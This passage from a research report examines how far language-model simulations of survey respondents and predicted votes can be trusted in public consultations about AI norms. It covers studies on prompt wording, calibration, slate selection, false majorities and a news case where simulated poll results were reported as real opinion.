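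In 2026, Verasight built a more elaborate system that took simulated people from US census data and used the answers of about 15,000 survey respondents to estimate each one's party, ideology, past vote and other attitudes. These are detailed personas, not participant records, because no real person held that exact set of views. Across 16 questions, the error averaged 6.6 points, ranging from 1.8 on the vote for Congress to 12.8 on how much people had heard about a US strike in Venezuela.

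Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. With real people chosen at random, the same increase would reduce the standard error of a 50% share from 2.2 points to 0.7. Telling the model to reason step by step about each person's profile had a much larger effect, reducing the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

Verasight's system also made Democrats and Republicans look too evenly divided, whereas Crainic and colleagues found that simulations exaggerated the difference between the parties. Organisers therefore can't correct every prediction on the assumption that the model exaggerates party differences.

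### Different versions of the same record

Two recent studies varied the form in which the model received a participant's record. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) used 100 people from the panel that Peng and colleagues used. They compared the raw transcript of a person's answers with a three-part profile of the person's background, decision-making and values.

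Predictions were more accurate with the profile than with the transcript, by 1.27 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 1.19 points for GPT-5.4-mini. Deleting the profile's section headings made no detectable difference, but including the part about what the person values improved accuracy by 1.44 and 1.22 points. Most of the improvement came from questions about prices. When Ye, Deng and Candogan gave each of the 17 tasks equal weight, the profile's overall advantage over the transcript remained significant only for GPT-5.4-mini.

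*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a Dutch panel that questions the same people year after year. The researchers predicted 500 people's 2023 answers from 34 background facts, a summary of earlier answers, or that summary plus the earlier answers closest in meaning to the new questions.

| Model | Exact matches, background facts only | Exact matches, summary and similar answers |
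|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.5% | 53.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 50.7% | 53.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.6% | 51.0% |

Seeing a participant's earlier answers improved every model's predictions by about two points, but it hardly narrowed the gap between models. The best and worst models were 2.9 points apart without those answers and 2.4 points apart with them.

The simulated distributions of answers improved more clearly. For GPT 5.4, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real distributions fell from 0.375 with background facts to 0.306 with the fullest version of the record. This is the best evidence that a record can improve totals as well as predictions about individuals. But the remaining divergence is large. On a yes/no question that splits people evenly, a divergence of 0.306 would mean that the simulated answers split more unevenly than 95 to 5.

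### Changing the instruction while keeping the record

A direct test of prompt wording has to keep the participants, their records, the questions and the model the same. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) ran a small test of this kind in *LLMs as survey respondents*. Using surveys about automated cars and light electric vehicles, they gave the model some of a person's answers and had it predict the rest. The wording test covered 100 people, and the model saw half of each person's answers.

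Four versions of the instruction told the model, in different words, to give answers consistent with the person's earlier ones. One told the model to use what "can be inferred" from the earlier answers, and another to use what "follows from" them. The other two told it to keep to the person's values and logic. A fifth version told the model to contradict the earlier answers.

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl measured agreement between predicted and real answers with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa:

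κ = 1 − D(observed) ÷ D(chance)

D(observed) is the average squared distance between the predicted and the real answers. D(chance) is what that average would be if the predictions were unrelated to the real answers. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

| Model | Lowest κ, four similar instructions | Highest κ, four similar instructions | κ, instruction to contradict |
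|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.605 | 0.621 | −0.449 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.568 | 0.585 | −0.418 |
| Mistral 4 Small | 0.532 | 0.564 | −0.327 |

Encouragingly, the models responded strongly to changes in the instruction's meaning, but their accuracy barely moved when only the wording changed. The differences between the four similar instructions were well within the margins of error.

But the test covers only a narrow range of wordings. All four instructions asked for the same kind of consistency, and none changed the survey question, the answer scale or the order of the record. A consultation's organisers might choose between prompts that differ much more, such as asking what a participant would say now or what they would accept after discussion. The test also doesn't show whether each instruction produced the same level of predicted support for a statement, because kappa measures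 agreement with people.

The amount of information in the record affected predictions more than the instruction's wording did. Predictions improved when Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl increased the share of known answers from about 20% to 50%. On the survey about light electric vehicles, language models given only 20% of the answers did no better than a simple method that picks an answer by its similarity to one the person has already given.

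Each model also tended to give certain questions higher or lower ratings than people did, regardless of how many of those people's answers it had seen. In a consultation, this would distort the predicted support for particular statements.

### Equal accuracy, different majorities

Two prompts can be equally accurate and still favour different statements. Suppose 100 people consider two rules, one saying that a chatbot should refuse to give medical advice and the other that it should give the advice with a warning. The organisers use each of two prompts to predict everyone's approval of both rules.

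| Rule | Real support | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 52% | 62% | 42% |
| Give advice with a warning | 48% | 38% | 58% |

With prompt A, the model predicts that ten opponents of the first rule support it and that ten supporters of the second oppose it. With prompt B, it makes the opposite mistakes. With either prompt, the model is right in 180 of 200 predictions, or 90%, and its estimate of support for each rule is off by ten points. But it identifies the rule with majority support only with prompt A.

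For yes/no predictions about the same people, the difference between two prompts' estimates of support has an upper limit:

|support under A − support under B| ≤ error rate of A + error rate of B

If both prompts are 90% accurate, their estimates can differ by up to 20 points, as they do in the example, or by up to 50 if both are 75% accurate. The difference will usually be smaller, because many of a prompt's mistakes cancel out and two prompts often make the same mistakes. The organisers can't tell how much smaller from accuracy alone, so they have to run both prompts on the same participants and compare the totals.

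### Predicting votes inside a consultation

Counting predicted preferences is older than today's language models. Fish and colleagues describe earlier work on "virtual democracy", which used conventional machine learning to predict people's choices about autonomous vehicles, food donations and kidney exchanges. Such predictions can fill in missing votes in online consultations. A large Polis conversation may have thousands of comments, and most people vote on fewer than 100.

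Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, tested whether a language model could predict the missing votes, mainly using data from the Bowling Green consultation. They used a 170-billion-parameter model not trained to follow instructions. The prompt described a "digital town hall", listed up to 30 of a participant's most recent votes with the text of each comment, and ended with a new comment for the model to complete with "Agree" or "Disagree". Polis also lets participants pass, but the prompt did not include that option.

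The predictions were almost perfectly calibrated, so when the model put the probability of agreement at 70%, participants agreed about 70% of the time. Small and colleagues don't report overall accuracy, but we can work out a minimum. The model was at least 90% confident in more than half of its predictions, and its confidence in the more likely of two answers can't be below 50%. If it was calibrated, it must have been right more than 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of the time.

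A model can be calibrated across a whole consultation and still get the totals for individual comments wrong. Suppose 65% of participants agree with one comment and 45% with another. A model that gives every participant a 55% probability of agreeing with each comment is perfectly calibrated, because 55% of all the votes are in favour, but it wrongly predicts a majority for the second comment. Small and colleagues also used a single prompt, so their results do not show whether the probabilities would change with another wording.

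In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), models given additional training on data about people's choices predicted which of two policies a person preferred about 70–77% of the time. The models were more accurate for participants who described themselves as younger, liberal and college-educated, so errors in the predicted totals could depend on who takes part.

The platform Remesh uses a method called elicitation inference. Participants vote on some of each other's answers and choose between pairs of them. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) explains that Remesh uses these votes to predict the missing ones, then uses both the actual and predicted votes to calculate the published percentage of participants who agree with each answer.

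Konya, Qiu and colleagues, in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, introduced a model for this task called STUMP. A language model turns each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and STUMP learns another list for each participant from their votes. In a simplified version, the probability that participant i agrees with statement α is

P(i agrees with α) = σ(uᵢ · W eₐ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

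Here eₐ represents the statement, uᵢ represents the participant, and W is a table of weights that STUMP also learns from the votes. Nobody asks the language model a question about the participant, so there is no instruction, persona or answer order to change. The statement's wording and the choice of language model still matter, because the model produces the numbers in eₐ from that wording.

Bakker and colleagues (2022) and the Habermas Machine (2024), both from DeepMind, use personal reward models. These are language models trained on people's ratings to score how much a person would like a statement, given that person's written opinion. Each system drafts several statements, scores each one for every member of a group, and combines the scores to choose among them. Training makes the scores depend less on the wording of an instruction and more on whose ratings the developers collected.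 The group's members then rate the chosen statements themselves, so a wrong prediction may give them a worse draft but doesn't count as their vote.

### Accurate votes, inaccurate totals

In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) tested whether predicted votes preserve the level of support for each statement. They compared several methods, including STUMP, on consultations from Polis, Remesh and the French platform Make.org. On three of the consultations, they also prompted the language model Qwen3-8B with each participant's earlier votes, using one simple instruction.

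For each statement, the researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval for the approval rate from the real votes, then checked whether the rate was still inside it after the method had filled in the missing votes. If the votes that people cast are a random sample of all the votes they would cast, an accurate method should pass this test for about 95% of statements, but no method did so in any consultation.

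Accuracy on individual votes explained only about 5% of the variation in this result across methods and consultations (R² = 0.05). In an example from Lequeu and colleagues, a method predicts 75% of the hidden votes correctly, but approval of one popular proposal falls from 80% to 40%. In their tests, STUMP offered the best compromise between accurate votes and accurate totals.

They also varied how many of each participant's votes the methods could use, from one to 16 or all of them. More votes made the individual predictions more accurate, but the share of statements with a plausible approval rate hardly changed. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl similarly found that models misjudge particular questions however much of the record they see.

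Some of this distortion may come from the counting rule rather than the predictions. Lequeu and colleagues turned every prediction into a vote for or against before counting. Adding up the probabilities instead might help, but the totals would be right only if the probabilities were calibrated for each statement separately.

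## When does a shift in predictions turn a minority into a majority?

A shift in predictions reverses a result when it is larger than the margin, which is the distance in percentage points between a statement's support and the majority threshold. If 46% of people would approve of an AI norm, a prompt that raises predicted support by five points produces a false majority, but a three-point rise does not. Organisers don't know the true support or the size of the shift, but they can calculate how likely a reversal is under stated assumptions.

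### The parts of a predicted topline

For a single statement, the support that a model predicts with prompt j is

Sⱼ = T + B + Dⱼ + E

T is the true support. B is the shared bias, the average error over all prompts the organisers might reasonably have used. Dⱼ is prompt j's deviation from that average. E is the sampling error, which arises because the organisers simulate a limited number of people and the model's answers are partly random.

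Simulating more people reduces only the sampling error E, which has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) when n answers are independent and average support is p. The table assumes true support of 46%, no shared bias, and prompt deviations with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points.

| Simulated people | Standard deviation of sampling error | Combined with prompt deviation | Chance of a false majority |
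|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.8 points | 30% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 6.2 points | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 6.0 points | 25% |

With 10,000 simulated people, the usual margin of error would be about one point either way. The result would look precise, but the chance of a false majority would still be one in four.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, illustrate the problem with a true share of 40% and a simulated share of 60%. As simulated answers accumulate, the confidence interval narrows around 60% and soon excludes the true 40%. By the standard formula, 1,000 answers would give an interval from 57% to 63%, which wrongly indicates a clear majority.

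To avoid this false precision, Huang and colleagues limit the number of simulated answers to the largest number for which the intervals still contain the real result on most of a set of questions that people have already answered. They use this number to estimate how many human respondents would be as informative as the model. On 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys, GPT-4o had the highest estimate of eight models, at about 58 people. A yes/no survey of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points, so predicted support of 40% or 60% would not show which side has the majority. This comparison is rough because the Pew questions had five ordered answers. The estimate also applies to one fixed prompt, and Huang and colleagues leave the effect of changing the prompt to future work.

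### Why a new wording moves everyone at once

If a new wording moved each simulated person in a random direction, most of the changes would cancel out in a large sample. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) measures how much they cancel in practice. Helm and Priebe asked 100 shopper personas whether they would buy a product that a customer had described. Fifty paraphrases described sneakers and 25 described boots, and ten Mistral and Qwen models answered each one 20 times.

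They model the answers in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, and higher probabilities have positive log-odds. The probability that persona i says yes to paraphrase j is given by

logit(pᵢⱼ) = logit(pᵢ) + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the persona's baseline probability, uⱼ is the paraphrase's effect on all personas, and εᵢⱼ is its additional effect on this persona. The εᵢⱼ terms largely average out across many personas, but uⱼ does not, so it contributes to the prompt deviation D.

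In nine of the models, the shared part accounted for between 9% and 48% of the variance due to wording. The tenth model always answered yes. By these estimates, a shared shift of one standard deviation would move a persona from 50% to between 57% and 83%, depending on the model. The shifts may be smaller in a consultation, because these models answered with a single token and without reasoning, and because some of the paraphrases, such as "running shoes" for "sneakers", were not exact equivalents.

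Helm and Priebe also show that adding personas can make a false finding more likely. They split the sneaker paraphrases into two groups and used a sign test to check whether personas preferred one group. The test counts how many personas favor each group and treats each persona as independent evidence. Both groups described the same product, so the test should have found a difference only 5% of the time. With Qwen3-8B, it found a difference in 28% of trials with ten personas and 71% with 50. Every persona was given the same paraphrases, so the extra personas mostly repeated the same error.

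### One prompt and the best of ten

To isolate the effect of the prompt, assume that the organisers simulate enough people to make sampling error negligible. Also assume that the prompt deviations are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The chance that one randomly chosen prompt shows a majority is

P(one) = 1 − Φ((50 − T − B) ÷ σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the organisers try k prompts, the chance that at least one shows a majority is

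P(best of k) = 1 − Φ((50 − T − B) ÷ σ)ᵏ

If true support is 46%, σ is 6 points and there is no shared bias, the value in brackets is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. Φ(0.67) is about 0.75, so a single prompt wrongly predicts a majority about 25% of the time. All ten prompts correctly predict a minority only about 5% of the time.

| True support | One prompt shows a majority | Best of ten shows a majority |
|---|---|---|
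| 48% | 37% | 99% |
| 46% | 25% | 95% |
| 44% | 16% | 82% |
| 40% | 5% | 39% |
| 35% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 30% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

The highest of ten predictions, each from a different prompt, has an even chance of showing a majority when true support is 1.5 standard deviations below the threshold, or 41% here. With 100 prompts, that level of support falls only to about 35%, because very large deviations are rare. Prompt wording can also hide a true majority. If 54% of people approve of a norm, one random prompt will show a minority about 25% of the time.

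The results depend heavily on the assumed standard deviation of 6 points. When Shor and colleagues shuffled the facts in a persona, the standard deviations in their table ranged from 1.3 to 4.0 points. If a norm had 46% support, the highest of ten predictions would show a majority 82% of the time with a standard deviation of 4 points, but only 1% of the time with 1.3 points.

For norms with little support, the shape of the distribution matters too. If one prompt in 100 had a serious flaw, such as a reversed answer scale, and added more than 20 points to predicted support, then ten random prompts would include at least one flawed prompt almost 10% of the time. The figure of 0.4% for true support of 30% would then be far too low.

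### Correlated and biased prompts

Ten prompts for the same consultation will probably have correlated deviations, because they may use the same model, the same participant records and similar wording. The correlation makes it harder to find an unusually favourable prompt, but it also makes agreement between prompts less informative. The next table again assumes true support of 46%, σ of 6 points and no shared bias.

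| Correlation between any two prompts | Best of ten shows a majority | Average of ten shows a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 24% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |

Averaging ten prompts nearly eliminates the false majority if the prompts are independent, but it is hardly better than using a single prompt if the correlation between them is 0.9. Ten paraphrases of one instruction may therefore be much weaker evidence than ten prompts that differ in model, persona format and answer scale.

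Averaging predictions across prompts does not remove a bias that all the prompts share, and it can make a wrong result more likely. Suppose true support is still 46%, but every prompt overstates it by 8 points in addition to its own deviation. One random prompt then shows a majority 75% of the time, while the average of ten independent prompts shows one 98% of the time. If the prompts instead understate support by 8 points, even the highest of ten predictions shows a majority only 21% of the time.

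The bias can also differ between statements. For example, the pro-technology lean that Peng and colleagues found in digital twins might raise predicted support for permissive AI norms and lower it for strict ones. Detecting such a bias requires answers from real people, because comparing prompts that all share it won't reveal it. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used human answers to correct simulated estimates for two panel surveys on nutrition, politics and economics. The correction reduced the bias from between 24% and 86% to below 5%.

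### Averaging probabilities or counting people

The size of a shift also depends on how the organisers calculate support from the predictions. They can average the predicted probabilities of approval or count everyone whose probability is above 0.5.

If 100 people each have a predicted approval probability of 0.48, average support is 48%, but the count of people above 0.5 is zero. A new wording that adds 0.1 to everyone's log-odds raises them from −0.08 to 0.02, which corresponds to a probability of 0.505. The average rises 2.5 points to 50.5%, while the count rises from zero to 100, so both methods now show a majority.

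A small shift of d in everyone's log-odds changes the average by about d times the mean of p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, a shift of 0.1 can move the average by at most 2.5 points. The change in the count has no such limit, because it depends on how many people are just below the cutoff.

Counting is not always the less stable method, as the last of these invented groups shows.

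| Predicted probabilities of 100 people | Shift in log-odds | Average | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.48 | 0.1 | 48.0% → 50.5% | 0 → 100 |
| 30 at 0.90, 40 at 0.48, 30 at 0.10 | 0.1 | 49.2% → 50.7% | 30 → 70 |
| 45 at 0.90, 55 at 0.10 | 0.5 | 46.0% → 50.7% | 45 → 45 |

In the last group, nobody's probability is close to the cutoff, so small increases in everyone's probability raise the average above half without changing the count. Counting is more stable than averaging when the model is sure about most participants, and less stable when it is unsure. For a new AI norm, many predictions may well be close to 0.5.

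Averaging is also more accurate if the probabilities are calibrated for the statement. We would then expect 48 people in the first group to approve before the wording change, not zero.

When a vote can have several winners, the voting rule also matters. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) had language models fill in ballots for participants in a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, on which local projects to fund. They measured consistency by how often the model and human results agreed on which of two projects came out ahead. Individual ballots averaged only 5.7% consistency in the actual vote. The winning projects were much more consistent, especially under rules that give groups of voters influence in proportion to their size. Those rules averaged 69.9%, 31.6% higher than a rule that funds the most popular projects until the money runs out.

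Part of this advantage arose because proportional rules tend to fund more projects. But when Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winners, consistency was still 22.8% higher for equal shares, one of the proportional rules. A yes/no majority has only one result, so no other winners can reduce the effect of an error.

### When only the order matters

The slate-selection process of Fish and colleagues has no fixed cutoff for approval. To choose k statements for n participants, it finds the roughly n ÷ k participants who rate each candidate statement highest, and scores the statement by the lowest rating in that group. It selects the statement with the highest score, assigns that statement's group to it, and repeats the procedure with the remaining participants.

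Consider four participants, three candidate statements and a slate of two, so that each statement represents two people.

| Statement | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Participant 4 | Second-highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Y | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Z | 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.7 |

The process picks X for participants 1 and 2, and then Y for participants 3 and 4. A new prompt would not change these picks if it added half a point to every rating, halved every rating, or applied any other increasing transformation to all of them, because each step depends only on which of two ratings is higher.

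The slate can change if the shift differs between statements. If the new prompt raises only Z's score by half a point, to 4.2, Z replaces X. A shift that differs between people can change whom a statement represents. If the prompt adds 2.5 points only to participant 3's predicted ratings, perhaps because it changes how that person's writing style affects the predictions, participant 3's rating of X becomes 4.5, and participant 3 replaces participant 2 among the people X represents.

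A prompt can change the order of participants' predicted ratings even if it pushes the model towards higher digits equally for everyone. The query returns an expected rating, which moves more when the model is uncertain. Say the model is certain that one participant will choose 3, but gives another equal chances of choosing 1 or 4, for an expected rating of 2.5. If a new prompt adds 0.3 to the log-odds for each step up the scale, the first participant stays at 3.0 and the second rises to 3.13. The second now ranks above the first, so no single increasing transformation could turn the old ratings into the new ones.

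### A guarantee for bounded errors

Boehmer and colleagues prove that a slate stays approximately representative, assuming that each participant's predicted rating of every possible statement is within β of their true rating. The query that drafts statements also has an error, since it may return a statement that its supporters rate up to δ lower than the best available one.

The guarantee covers groups large enough to deserve a statement of their own. If all members of such a group would rate some statement at θ or higher, at least one of them must be assigned a statement that they truly rate at θ − (2β + δ) or higher. For example, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0, if every member would rate the same statement 5, at least one must be assigned a statement they rate 4 or higher. If the drafting query makes further errors, such as missing the most popular statement, a group must be larger to be covered.

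The prediction error counts twice. It can make a good statement look up to β worse than it is, so the process passes over it, and it can also make the statement that a participant receives look up to β better than it is.

The matching lower bound means that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss with the same queries. In the proof, the prediction query returns 1 + β for every participant and every drafted statement, although the true ratings are either 1 or 1 + 2β. Both ratings are within β of the prediction, so an algorithm cannot distinguish the statements participants like from those they dislike.

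These are worst cases, and the process did better than the guarantee in simulations with random errors. But when Boehmer and colleagues simulated moderate errors in both queries, including a β of 1, 45 of 100 slates failed the exact standard of representation, compared with none when the queries were perfect. The proof also assumes that the process tries every possible statement length, while the practical system tries only some of them to save money.

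A known β would also help with majority counts. Anyone whose predicted rating is at least β above the cutoff must truly approve, so a majority is certain if more than half of the participants have predicted ratings that high. With a cutoff of 3 and a β of 1, more than half would need predicted ratings of 4 or higher.

Fish and colleagues measured an average error of 0.93 levels, but β must cover the largest error, so their average doesn't guarantee that nobody loses more than 1.86 levels. If 450 of their 500 predictions were off by 0.7 levels and the other 50 by 3 levels, the average would still be 0.93, but β would have to be at least 3. The limit on losses, 2β, would then be at least 6 levels, which is the full range of the 0 to 6 scale, so the guarantee would not rule out any loss.

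β would also have to hold for every statement that the process might draft, while the 500 predictions covered only five test statements and one prompt. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) points out that the properties of simulated answers depend on the particular model, version, prompt and settings, and that researchers have to establish them for each procedure and application. A second prompt could have the same average error and a much larger maximum.

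## Could a prompt writer decide which AI norms appear to have majority support?

A prompt writer could decide the result for an AI norm that about half the public supports, if the organisers count predictions as votes and nobody else checks the prompt. Reversing the result for a norm with 75% support would be much harder. The writer's power depends on how many AI norms have close to 50% support, how easily the writer can try other prompts, and whether real participants vote afterwards.

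### Predicting what people think about AI

In the pilot funded by OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, Fish and colleagues used predicted ratings to help choose a slate of statements about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. This is a less demanding use of predictions than reporting what share of the public approves of each statement.

The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public input on AI, has collected answers from real people that could be used to test such reports. It asks an international sample about AI every two months in its Global Dialogues. Its *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people across 70 countries.

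The Collective Intelligence Project turns public priorities into tests of AI models on a platform called Weval. *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025, reports that the tests influenced model training, safety decisions and release plans. For one set of tests, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped to define political bias in AI, which led to 107 evaluation criteria. If language-model predictions replaced these participants, the wording of the prompt could affect which criteria a developer's model has to meet.

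The organisation has also designed a test of whether models can predict people's answers, which the Collective Intelligence Project describes in *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*. It works as follows:

1. The prompt describes a group by traits such as region, age, religion and whether its members live in a city.
2. The prompt also reports how the group answered some earlier questions. In the organisation's example, 70% of urban American women aged 18 to 25 found emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable, and 40% were neutral about bonds with fictional characters.
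3. The model predicts how the group answered a new question, such as how acceptable it is to form an emotional bond with an AI chatbot. It must give a percentage for every answer option.
4. The evaluators compare these percentages with the group's real answers.

The evaluators also check whether more information about a group improves the model's predictions, and whether the model predicts some populations better than others. Agnew, the organisation's research director, says the aim is to find out which communities a model may systematically misrepresent. The organisation planned a leaderboard of models, but published no scores in either the announcement or its review of 2025.

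A model can score well and still be wrong about which statements have majority support. If 52% of a group approves of a statement and the model predicts 49%, the prediction is only three points off but wrongly puts approval in the minority.

The person who writes the test prompt also chooses which earlier answers to include. Fictional characters resemble chatbots more than pets do, so the prediction might change if the prompt included only the answer about fictional characters or only the one about pets. Suchecki and Florès found that models rely most on the traits that resemble the question, although they tested individual personas, not groups.

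### Which AI norms are close to 50%?

Human polls include both close and lopsided results. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults about their views of AI, not about rules for it. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) cites a 2025 KPMG survey of 42 countries that included questions about regulation. Some questions in the Global Dialogues were about how people and AI systems should behave.

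| Statement | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI romantic partners are acceptable | 17% | Collective Intelligence Project |
| An AI system should override established rules if it calculates a better outcome | 28% | Collective Intelligence Project |
| AI could make better decisions for me than my government representatives | 37% | Agnew |
| AI companions are acceptable for lonely people | 54% | Collective Intelligence Project |
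| AI is advancing too quickly | 63% | Pew Research Center |
| AI regulation is necessary | 70% | KPMG, cited by Connected by Data |
| More use of AI will make my personal information less secure | 71% | Pew Research Center |
| People should actively discourage children's attachment to AI | 73.1% | Collective Intelligence Project |

The largest error in Verasight's 16-question test of simulated respondents was 12.8 points. An error of that size would reverse only one of these eight results, the one on companions for lonely people, because the others are too lopsided. But the worst model in another Verasight test had an average error of 23 points, which would be enough to reverse six of the eight.

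These eight results cannot show how often norms have close results, because organisations tend to highlight striking findings. Close results may be rare in a consultation that drafts statements for broad appeal, but common in one that asks the public to settle a dispute between two rules.

The choice of statement can matter more than the choice of prompt. Support falls from 54% to 17% when the statement is about AI romantic partners instead of AI companions for lonely people. Whoever chooses the statements can therefore strongly influence which norms appear to have majority support, even if every prediction is accurate.

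The answer options can also determine whether any view has a majority. When Pew asked what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years, 40% of respondents expected a negative effect, 16% a positive one and 31% an equal mixture, while 13% were not sure, so no view had a majority. If Pew had offered only "positive" and "negative", and the 44% who gave neither answer had split evenly, 62% would have chosen "negative". A prompt writer who leaves out the middle option could create a majority in the same way.

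Errors in reporting human answers can have the same effect. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 37% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. *Democracy and AI* reports 58%, but for a comparison with local elected representatives. The questions may have been different, or the 58% may have been mistakenly taken from a separate finding that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project does not explain the difference, so a reader could cite its work as showing either minority or majority agreement.

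### Would wording move predictions about AI norms?

The main experiments on prompt wording covered topics other than AI norms. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl came closest with a survey about automated cars, but they measured accuracy, not total support. It is therefore uncertain how much a new prompt would change predicted support for a rule about chatbots.

Prompt and persona wording could change predictions more for new AI norms than for familiar political questions, because models are probably less certain about new norms. A participant record on the same topic may reduce that uncertainty.

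Real people's approval can also change when they learn more about an issue. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 77% of 1,001 registered American voters said maternal health needed to improve. The share rose to 86% after pollsters told them, among other things, that there are 17.9 maternal deaths per 100,000 births and that most are preventable. It rose most among those who knew least about the issue, including by 21 points among Republican women.

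The information gave people new reasons to be concerned, so this was more than a change of wording. It still matters for AI norms, since many people know little about AI. In Pew's survey, 48% of adults had heard or read "a lot" about AI, and another 48% had heard "a little". If people's views of a norm depend on what they have just read, there is no single correct level of support. An organiser would have to decide whether to predict what people think now or what they would think after learning more, and state that choice in the results.

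### A simulated majority in the news

In March 2026, a news story presented simulated answers as the views of real people. The answers came from a poll on maternal health that Heartland Forward, a nonprofit in Arkansas, had commissioned from Aaru, a company that simulates survey respondents with AI.

On 19 March, the news site Axios published an interview with Olivia Walton, the founder of Heartland Forward's maternal health centre. *Olivia Walton* (2026) reported that, according to new findings by Aaru, "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses". Axios later updated the story to identify Aaru as an AI simulation research firm and added an editor's note about the change, but the sentence still refers to "a majority of people".

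In Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), small majorities of the simulated respondents trusted physicians (52.6%) and nurses (52.1%). A prompt that lowered both figures by three points would have removed both majorities. Heartland Forward also reported that physicians and nurses had majority trust "in every audience". If so, trust in most audiences must have been close to 50%, and the same shift could have changed the result for many of them.

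Heartland Forward disclosed the simulation at the end of its summary, explaining that Aaru simulates "thousands of individuals" from demographic and behavioural data. But the summary does not include the survey questions, the prompts, the name of the model or the exact number of simulated people. Without the questions, readers cannot check whether Aaru asked about people's own doctors, as Axios reported, or about physicians in general. Heartland Forward also claims that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to bias. Simulated respondents don't get tired, but their answers change with the wording, the persona and the order of the options.

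On 31 March, Axios cited another of the simulated results, that 88% of Americans recognise maternal mortality as a serious issue. The sentence reporting it in *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) attributes the finding to the nonprofit and does not mention simulation. Heartland Forward also presented the results in a press release as knowledge of what Americans in every region support.

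Axios's statement about trust was probably true. O'Reilly (2026), in *Most Americans lack confidence in health info from federal leaders*, describes a February poll of nearly 1,700 US adults in which the vast majority trusted public health information from their own primary care doctors. But the simulated figures were weak evidence for a majority, because simulated polls are often wrong by more than three points.

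The more lopsided results were less fragile. In the simulation, three policies, including paid maternity leave, had between 75.7% and 79.2% support. In the human poll described above, which the same campaign commissioned in July, 13 of 15 policy proposals had at least 80% support. The proposals may not have been the same, so the comparison is rough, but both polls showed large majorities for action on maternal health.

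The case shows that a narrow simulated result can reach the public as a fact about people, without the information needed to check it, although nothing published about the case suggests that anyone chose a prompt to produce a majority. This may become more common. The survey company Qualtrics now lets clients combine human and simulated panels on one platform, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026). FiftyPlusOne, which calculates polling averages, excludes both fully simulated polls and polls that mix human and simulated responses.

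### One norm and two prompts

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A consultation asks 100 people about AI companions and then predicts who would approve of the rule "AI companies may offer companion chatbots to lonely adults". The organisers are choosing between two questions for the prompt:

- **"Accept" prompt:** "Based on this participant's answers, would they accept this rule?"
- **"Support" prompt:** "Based on this participant's answers, would they support this rule?"

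Either would be a reasonable way to ask about approval. The model, the participant records and the rule stay the same.

| What participants wrote | Number of people | Probability of yes, "accept" | Probability of yes, "support" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companions help lonely people | 40 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Companions have both benefits and risks | 30 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Companions make people dependent | 30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

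With the "accept" prompt, expected support is 40 × 0.90 + 30 × 0.55 + 30 × 0.10 = 55.5 of 100 people. With the "support" prompt, it is 34 + 12 + 1.5 = 47.5. The 30 people with mixed views account for more than half of the eight-point difference.

The gap is larger if the organisers count everyone with a probability above 0.5 as a supporter. The "accept" prompt then gives 70% support and the "support" prompt gives 40%. The organisers could therefore publish 40%, 47.5%, 55.5% or 70% for the same rule.

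The predictions from both prompts might be accurate. People can accept a rule that they wouldn't actively support, so real participants might also answer the two questions differently. In that case, it would be a mistake to report either result as "approval" without saying what the model had predicted. But if 52% of real participants said yes to both questions, the prediction from the "support" prompt would have missed a real majority.

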